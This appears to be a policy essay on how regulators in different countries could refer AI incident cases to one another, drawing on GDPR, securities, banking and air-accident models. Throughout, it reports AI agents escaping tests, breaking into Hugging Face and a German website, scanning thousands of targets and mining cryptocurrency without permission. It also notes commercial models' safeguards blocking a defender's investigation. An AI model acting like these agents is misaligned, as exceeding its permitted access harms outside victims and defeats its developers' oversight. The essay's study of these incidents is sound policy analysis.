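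In the United States, the Office of the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber defence agency, CISA, did not immediately respond to questions about the break-in (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*). Gold contrasts the strict rules for laboratories that handle dangerous viruses with the lack of any for keeping AI agents inside a test. The FRONTIER Act, which would require incident reports, reached the House two days after OpenAI's disclosure.

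The federal government had one strong power, the export controls it had used against Anthropic in June. But the Trump administration otherwise preferred voluntary measures and did not want to burden American developers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Models Escaped and Hacked a Company in Cybersecurity Test Gone Wrong*. Export controls are also meant to protect American security and foreign policy interests, and the department does not have to use them when an American model has taken over a German website.

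### Five kinds of gap

To act, a regulator needs legal power, evidence and a reason to spend money on the case. The table shows which of these was missing in five situations.

| Situation | Real case | What the regulator could use | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer inside, victim outside | California and the German website | OpenAI's offices, staff and records | Legal power, because SB 53 did not cover the incident |
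| Developer outside, victim inside | The EU and the German website | A reporting duty and, from August, power to demand documents | Evidence at first; legal power is still in dispute |
| Only servers or customers inside | The places that host the four accounts OpenAI's models entered | The hosts' computers and records | Probably the will to act, since little harm happened there |
| Openly released weights | Italy and downloaded copies of DeepSeek's model | Orders against DeepSeek | Evidence of who runs each copy, and practical power to stop them |
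| Harm spread thinly | The roughly 9,000 targets that one of Anthropic's models scanned | At most, a trace in each target's records | Evidence, and legal power below the harm thresholds |

The first two rows describe the same incident. California could have obtained OpenAI's records fairly easily, but it had no rule that covered the incident. The EU had a rule that might cover it, but the EU relied on OpenAI and four outside researchers to find out what had happened. We cannot tell whether California would have wanted to act on behalf of a German website, because its law never required officials to decide whether to.

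A developer outside both places would be even harder to regulate. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that one of their models had connected to an outside server without permission and tried to mine cryptocurrency (ChinaTechNews, *When the sandbox isn't safe*, 2026). If that server had been in Ohio, its owner would have depended on the Chinese developers to disclose what had happened. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI.

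In the third row, OpenAI's models used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and another to store data. Officials in the country where such a service keeps its servers could order it to preserve its records, which might be the best evidence of where an attack came from. But they would be spending their own budget to help a victim in another country. Power over local customers is more useful, as Sweden showed when it fined its police for using Clearview.

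### Models that anyone can download

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can switch the model off, as Anthropic did in June, and may have records showing who used it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. The developer cannot recall those copies or see what people do with them, so an order to stop an attack would have to go to whoever is running the copy.

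For several days, Hugging Face thought it might be facing this situation. It had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, but could not tell whether they came from an openly released model or a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed. It learned the answer when OpenAI checked its own systems and came forward. Someone running a downloaded model from a rented server would have had good reason to keep quiet, and no regulator would have known which country to ask for help.

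Regulators have more power before a model's weights are released, but only the home regulator can stop the release. Afterwards, a host regulator can order websites to remove the file, pursue local users it can identify, and require cloud companies on its territory to cut off a customer. These steps make the model harder to obtain and run, but they do not affect copies on private machines or in countries that take no action.

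A national ban has the same limit. Days before OpenAI's disclosure, the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). The ban could stop American companies from releasing or using such models, but not a Chinese developer from publishing one or a criminal in a third country from running it.

Restricting the release of open models would also hinder defenders. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It instead used GLM-5.2, an openly released Chinese model. A ban that covered GLM-5.2 would have deprived Hugging Face of that tool without affecting OpenAI's research model, which was never public. The case for controlling releases will become stronger if OpenAI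 is right that open models will soon be as capable as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

### Small harms in many places

One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets before breaking into a single company. In another of the three cases, a model put a harmful program online, and it ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. Most of those affected probably lost little or nothing, and few would have thought to call a regulator.

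Larger losses could also stay below the thresholds. Suppose an agent cost 9,000 businesses $100,000 each, with 100 of those businesses in each of 90 countries. Each country would lose $10 million, which might look like ordinary cybercrime. The worldwide total would be $900 million, still below the $1 billion threshold in SB 53. Only the developer would probably have records of the whole attack, and it might not look at them. Anthropic looked at its records only after OpenAI's disclosure.

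Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report what a model did as well as the damage it caused. Developers would have to disclose unexpected behaviour, dangerous new abilities and their own security failures, even if nobody was hurt. This would produce many more reports, some of them trivial, and could discourage companies from looking for problems. To limit this, they suggest allowing developers to report less urgent incidents periodically, and to combine or anonymise them.

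OpenAI has asked California for a narrower change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The company wants the law to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not cover the German website, where the agents stole nothing, or most of the 9,000 targets that Anthropic's model only scanned.

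## How can one regulator hand a case to another, and would that work for AI?

When OpenAI's agents took over the German website, the victim was in Germany and the developer's records were in California. The obvious solution was for one regulator to pass the case to the other, but no law required it.

A referral needs five things to work. The receiving body must have the power to take the case and act on it. It also needs a duty to answer, even if only to decline, and a deadline for answering. Both regulators need permission to share evidence, usually through an information gateway, a legal provision that lets a regulator share confidential information with a named class of other bodies. The referring regulator needs a remedy if nothing happens, such as the right to act on its own. State railway laws like Ohio's allowed cases to be referred to the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) but could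 not require it to answer.

| Arrangement | Who receives the case | Duty to answer | Deadline | Evidence sharing | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection | Lead authority | Yes | One month for requests; 15 months for most draft decisions from 2027 | Yes | Emergency measures; a binding vote |
| US SAFE WEB Act | Federal Trade Commission | No | None | Yes | None |
| Securities memorandum | The other country's regulator | Yes, but not legally binding | None | Yes | Pressure from other members |
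| Bank supervisors' colleges | Home supervisor | In the EU | Four months for EU capital decisions | Yes | EU mediation; the host can restrict the bank |
| Air accident rules | Country where the crash happened | Yes | 30 days, then 12 months if possible | Yes | Little in practice |
| AI institutes' network | Nobody | No | None | "As appropriate" | None |

### Europe's lead authorities

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closest to meeting all five conditions. A company that handles personal data across the EU deals mainly with one lead authority, in the country where it has its main European establishment. For Meta, Google and OpenAI, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. If an Austrian complains about Meta, the Austrian authority passes the case to the Irish commission, which investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. They have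 four weeks to object. If the authorities cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, made up of the national authorities, settles the dispute by a binding vote.

Objections from other regulators can change the result considerably. Ireland began investigating WhatsApp's privacy notices in December 2018 and took two years to produce a draft decision, which proposed a fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight other authorities objected. After the European Data Protection Board ruled on the dispute, Ireland announced a fine of €225 million in September 2021, almost three years after the case began.

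An authority can also ask another for help, and the other must reply within a month. If no reply comes, the authority that asked can take temporary measures in its own country and ask the board for an urgent decision. The European Commission's 2024 review of the GDPR counted nearly 1,000 formal requests for help and about 12,300 informal ones, so officials evidently prefer requests that carry no deadline. But the emergency powers are useful. Norway, which also applies the GDPR, used them in July 2023 to temporarily ban Meta from using people's behaviour to target advertisements without their consent. By the end of October the board had told Ireland to extend the ban to the whole European Economic Area.

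In 2025 the EU adopted a regulation to speed up the ordinary procedure. From April 2027 a lead authority will normally have 15 months to send out its draft decision, or 12 in simple cases, and can take up to a year more in complex ones. Ireland's WhatsApp draft would have missed the normal deadline but met the extended one.

AI cases already pass through this system. OpenAI had no European establishment when Italy began investigating ChatGPT in 2023, so Italy could act alone. By the time Italy finished in December 2024, OpenAI had opened an Irish office, and the Italian authority sent its file to Dublin so that Ireland could pursue any ongoing infringements. Clearview never opened a European office and so had no lead authority. Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands each fined it separately. Under the GDPR, therefore, several regulators can act quickly against a company with no European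 office but can't make it pay, while a company with an office there has one lead regulator that acts more slowly but can enforce its fines.

### The SAFE WEB Act

Congress passed the US SAFE WEB Act in 2006 to help the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) deal with fraud that crosses borders. Under the Act, the FTC can pursue deceptive practices that harm only foreigners if important conduct took place in the United States. The FTC could therefore investigate the Ohio company for defrauding the woman in Kenya, even though Ohio's sales-call law might not cover her.

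The Act also lets the FTC demand documents from an American company on behalf of a foreign agency and share confidential files with that agency. The agency must be investigating fraud, deception or conduct similar to what American consumer law forbids. By 2019, the FTC had answered more than 130 requests for information from over 30 foreign agencies, or about ten a year in total, and had issued more than 115 demands for documents or testimony on their behalf, according to its testimony to Congress that year.

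The Act helped in the case of Ashley Madison, a Canadian dating site for people seeking affairs. Hackers published its customers' details in the summer of 2015. The FTC worked with the Canadian and Australian privacy commissioners and announced a settlement in December 2016, taking far less time than Ireland did with its WhatsApp case.

But the FTC does not have to help. It must consider whether the other country would do the same in return and whether the practice harms a significant number of people, so Kenya would have a stronger case with a hundred victims than with one. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has also found it harder to win money for victims. Congress last renewed the Act in 2020, and it is set to expire on 30 September 2027.

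The larger difficulty for AI is the Act's subject matter. An agent that lies to sell an investment fits the Act well, but one that escapes from a test and breaks into a German website has not deceived a consumer. The FTC might still argue that the developer misled the public about its safeguards.

### Securities regulators

Insider traders often use accounts abroad, so securities regulators needed a quick way to get foreign bank records. In 2002 their international organisation, IOSCO, drew up a memorandum under which members obtain such records for one another. About 130 regulators have signed it. Requests under it rose from 56 in 2003 to more than 3,000 a year by the mid-2010s.

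The memorandum's most useful rule for AI is that a regulator may not refuse another regulator's request just because the conduct would be legal in its own country. California would have needed this rule in the German case because SB 53 did not cover the incident. Under an equivalent memorandum for AI, California could have obtained OpenAI's records for Germany without deciding that OpenAI had broken Californian law.

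The memorandum is not legally binding and sets no deadline. It works mainly because, before a regulator joins, experts check that its national law allows it to collect and share the records. Many countries changed their laws to qualify. Members also regularly need one another's help, which gives each a reason to answer requests. AI regulators would have less of this mutual need. Most of the records are in California, so Germany would ask for help far more often than it could offer it.

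### Bank supervisors

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) had a holding company in Luxembourg, ran much of its business from London and operated in about 70 countries. No supervisor was responsible for the whole bank. In the late 1980s, several supervisors formed a college, a group that meets to share information about one bank, but it did not stop a fraud that cost depositors and creditors billions of dollars. Regulators closed the bank in July 1991.

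The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, responded in 1992 by saying that every international bank should have a home supervisor capable of overseeing its worldwide business. If the home supervisor doesn't meet that standard, the host can restrict the bank's operations or keep it out. Most large international banks now have a college of supervisors led by the home supervisor. These colleges generally share information and do not make decisions, but EU supervisors have four months to agree on how much capital a cross-border bank needs, and the European Banking Authority can settle some of their disputes.

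A college of regulators for each large AI developer would be easy to set up, because there are few such developers and it is clear who regulates them. California or a new federal regulator could chair OpenAI's college. The EU and Britain could compare what the company told each of them. That might have exposed any difference between its accounts of the July break-in. But the Basel rule works because a bank needs a licence in each country where it opens a branch, whereas a developer can sell subscriptions in Kenya without one.

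### Air accidents

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, deals with a problem that looks much closer to that of an escaped AI agent. An aircraft built in one country and registered in another can crash in a third. The country where it crashed must investigate and must notify the others promptly. The countries where the aircraft was designed, built and registered, and the country of its operator, can each send a representative, who may examine the wreckage and see the evidence. Those countries must supply relevant information if the investigators ask. The manufacturer's engineers usually attend as advisers.

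The investigators should send a preliminary report within 30 days and publish a final one within 12 months if they can. A country that receives a safety recommendation has 90 days to explain how it will respond, or why it will do nothing. Annex 13 also covers serious incidents that nearly became accidents, whereas SB 53 mostly requires actual harm.

If governments applied these rules to the German website, Germany would lead the investigation. The United States would send a representative, OpenAI would provide its logs, and an American regulator would have to respond to Germany's recommendations. The investigation would not punish OpenAI, since assigning blame is not the purpose of an Annex 13 investigation. That restriction encourages companies to be frank, but victims would need a separate case to get compensation.

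Governments do not always follow the rules. IATA, the airlines' association, found that they had published final reports on only 57 per cent of accidents between 2018 and 2023. The country in charge may also have something to hide. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran in January 2020, killing 176 people, and then led the investigation itself. It did not send the flight recorders to France to be read until July. With AI, the investigating country is more likely to lack evidence than to hide it, because the developer holds most of the evidence and the country might have only the damaged computer.

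### The AI institutes

Ten members, including Kenya, the European Commission, Britain and the United States, launched a network of government AI institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described the members as technical organisations that would share research and test results "as appropriate", but gave them no power over developers and set no deadlines.

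In December 2025, the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made Britain its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name reflects the network's work. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on good practice in testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The American member also has a national purpose, as NIST, the US standards agency, says that taking part should help "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

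Shared testing methods would make a referral easier, because Kenya could trust a British test result without repeating the test. But the network could not have helped much in September 2026, even though Australia and the United States both belong to it. That month, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI model had got into files on a government website without permission. The head of an AI security company told Infosecurity Magazine that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose the agent in Australia's Medicare portal. The AI Security Institute had announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May, but neither could order OpenAI to hand over its records.

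### State attorneys general

American attorneys general often avoid the need for referrals by investigating together. Each uses their own state's law, so none has to hand their powers to another. In September 2026, 43 of them announced a settlement with the laboratory company Labcorp over a 2019 data breach at a debt collector it had used, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). Labcorp agreed to pay about $2.3 million, an average of about $53,000 per state, and to improve how it supervises its contractors.

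A group like this has far more staff and influence than one state, and a developer would find it hard to leave 43 markets. But each member needs a law that covers the harm. Only three states have frontier AI laws, so most members would have to use general consumer protection or data breach laws. Crowell & Moring reported that 26 attorneys general asked Congress the same week for uniform incident reporting with public findings, international coordination and no preemption of state laws. They would not have needed to ask for uniform reporting if joint investigations already gave them the information.

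### Britain's limit on who may be told

Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give officials more information to share. Companies it covers would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The UK government's *Information sharing* (2025) explains that regulators could exchange information with other British public bodies. If the information was about an identifiable business, recipients would generally need that business's consent to pass it on for purposes outside the rules.

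In October the British government proposed to restrict international sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, Telecompaper reported. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The proposal would let Britain tell Germany about an attack on a German website. But it would exclude Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya, which are four of the nine other members of the network of AI institutes that Britain coordinates.

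Suppose an AI agent used a British data centre to attack a hospital in Nairobi. The data centre's report might contain the best evidence of where the attack came from, but British regulators could not use this route to send it to Kenya. They might give it to an American agency, but the rule on sharing information onward could stop that agency from forwarding it.

Some limit is justified because incident reports describe weaknesses that a hostile government could exploit, and an authoritarian one might use the reports to prosecute people unfairly. MPs had earlier rejected, by 246 votes to 162, a narrower amendment aimed at prosecutions in countries without fair trials, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A fixed list of allies is easier to apply than a judgement about each country, but it treats South Korea, which has its own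 AI law, like a country with no regulator. IOSCO's method of checking each applicant's laws would protect secrets without excluding South Korea. Parliament could still change the limit, since the House of Lords is due to consider the Bill again on 7 December.

### When Washington interrupted foreign testing

Events in the autumn of 2026 showed how much Britain's own access to AI models depended on the United States. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first letting the AI Security Institute test it. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said nobody outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

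Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the institute until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A US official said the government wanted to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

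On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Infosecurity Magazine described the earlier policy as a block on every testing body outside the United States. Britain kept some access, because the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

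The interruption lasted about six weeks at most, but Britain had no legal means of ending it. The institute tests models under voluntary agreements, so developers had no duty to provide them, and Britain had nobody to appeal to when Anthropic didn't. Narayan lobbied for the change and said a summit with King Charles III helped ministers and technology executives reach it, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Kenya would be unlikely to solve the problem the same way.

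American officials had a reasonable case for testing first, since a model that finds software flaws can endanger anyone who has not fixed them. But British hospitals use much of the same software, and keeping British testers away delays repairs there. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August that the new federal framework was voluntary, so American developers did not have to submit to tests either. American officials could therefore interrupt foreign testing without guaranteeing that anyone in the United States would do it instead.

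Narayan did not promise that the renewed access would last. According to NDTV Profit, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### How AI differs from railways and power lines

A regulator may not know where to send a case about an AI agent until it has seen the developer's logs, so the developer's home regulator usually has to start the process. During the July break-in, OpenAI's models went through accounts on four other online services, and nobody could have listed in advance which countries would be involved. Regulators of railways and electricity had fixed routes to work from. Illinois knew that 23 miles of the rail route to New York lay within its borders, and Rhode Island knew where its electricity crossed into Massachusetts.

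A railway could also stop charging a rate that the Interstate Commerce Commission found unlawful, but nobody can recall the downloaded copies of a model. A referral about a dangerous model is therefore much more useful before release than after, but most existing arrangements begin only once something has gone wrong.

Speed is also a serious problem. Louisiana waited more than three years for the result of its petition about the Shreveport rates. A harmful program that one of Anthropic's models put online ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Even a response within the GDPR's one-month deadline would come far too late to stop such an attack. An AI referral system would need a duty officer who could receive a warning at any time, and a slower procedure for deciding who was at fault.

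But a developer that runs its own model can act faster than a railway could. Pipeline companies had to dig up and replace faulty welds, whereas Anthropic switched off two models worldwide on the evening it received the American export control letter. A referral that reached the right person quickly could therefore protect every country at once, as long as the model was still on the developer's servers.

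### Joint boards

One proposal would let regulators from the affected places decide a case together, as Congress intended when it created joint boards for electricity. A board hearing the German website case could combine California's power over OpenAI's records with Germany's knowledge of the harm.

The best objection is that nobody would agree on who should sit on the board. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets, and a board with a member for every affected country could be too large to decide anything. Members might also protect their own countries' companies, and a home regulator could refuse to set up the board, as the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission did for years.

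A narrower board could avoid much of this by collecting evidence and publishing findings while each regulator kept its own power to impose penalties, much like a concurrent hearing on electricity. The law could require the home regulator to convene a board when, say, three host regulators asked for one, and those three could sit on it. The board would still be too slow to help during an attack, but it could investigate the cause afterward.

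### Interstate compacts

California, New York and Illinois could sign a compact, a binding agreement between states, to run a single incident office and share the cost of expert staff. A foreign regulator could then contact one office instead of three. The office could also compare developers' reports and notice patterns that one state would miss.

The Constitution requires Congress to consent to some compacts, but in *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978) the Supreme Court allowed one without consent because its members gained no powers they lacked separately and could leave at any time. An office that only pooled existing state powers would have a good argument under that case that it did not need consent. The harder problem is that Congress may soon preempt the laws this compact would enforce. If the FRONTIER Act displaced state incident reporting, the office would have to work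 from the federal reports that attorneys general could receive under the Act.

A compact also wouldn't let the states make binding agreements with countries such as Germany or Kenya, because the Constitution requires Congress's consent for agreements with foreign powers. The compact would mostly help Americans harmed by American developers.

### A treaty body

An international agency could receive reports from every country, send inspectors and tell governments when a model puts their people at risk. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed a less formal arrangement in his Manchester Compact. ITPro reported that he is also opening the AI Security Institute's expertise to other countries.

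President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard, so the United States might well stay out. Negotiations can also take years. Governments signed the Chicago Convention in 1944 but did not adopt Annex 13 until 1951.

Governments can agree on a treaty faster if it asks less of them. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, they adopted a convention requiring countries to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders. It took effect the next month. A similar treaty for AI could require a government to pass on a warning without giving inspectors any power over its companies. The United States would find that easier to accept, though it might still refuse. The treaty would also depend on a domestic law requiring developers to report the incident to their own government first.

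### A duty to consider harm abroad

The most practical reform would change the law in the developer's home country. When a developer reported an incident, the home regulator would have to warn regulators in the countries affected. If a foreign regulator referred a case, the home regulator would have to say within a fixed time whether it would act, and why. It could still decline cases, but it could no longer ignore one because the victims lived abroad. Environmental law already has a version of this duty. Under the 1991 Espoo Convention, a country planning a project that could cause serious pollution across a border must notify its neighbours and take their comments into account.

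Taxpayers in California might object to paying for investigations that help Germans, but the stronger objection is that the Constitution leaves foreign policy to the federal government. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies sold in Europe before and during the Holocaust. The Court ruled 5–4 that the law interfered with the president's way of settling Holocaust-era insurance claims with European governments. A White House that had asked companies to withhold models from Britain might also object if California sent those companies' incident reports to Germany.

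The cost is easier to defend, because California collects taxes from the developers and would mostly be copying reports it had already received. Congress could avoid the constitutional problem by adding the duty to the FRONTIER Act and giving the new Under Secretary an information gateway to foreign regulators. The SAFE WEB Act shows that Congress will let an American agency help foreign victims when it expects help in return. Congress would need to add a deadline and let the foreign regulator ask a court to enforce it. Otherwise, the Under Secretary could leave Kenya's request unanswered.
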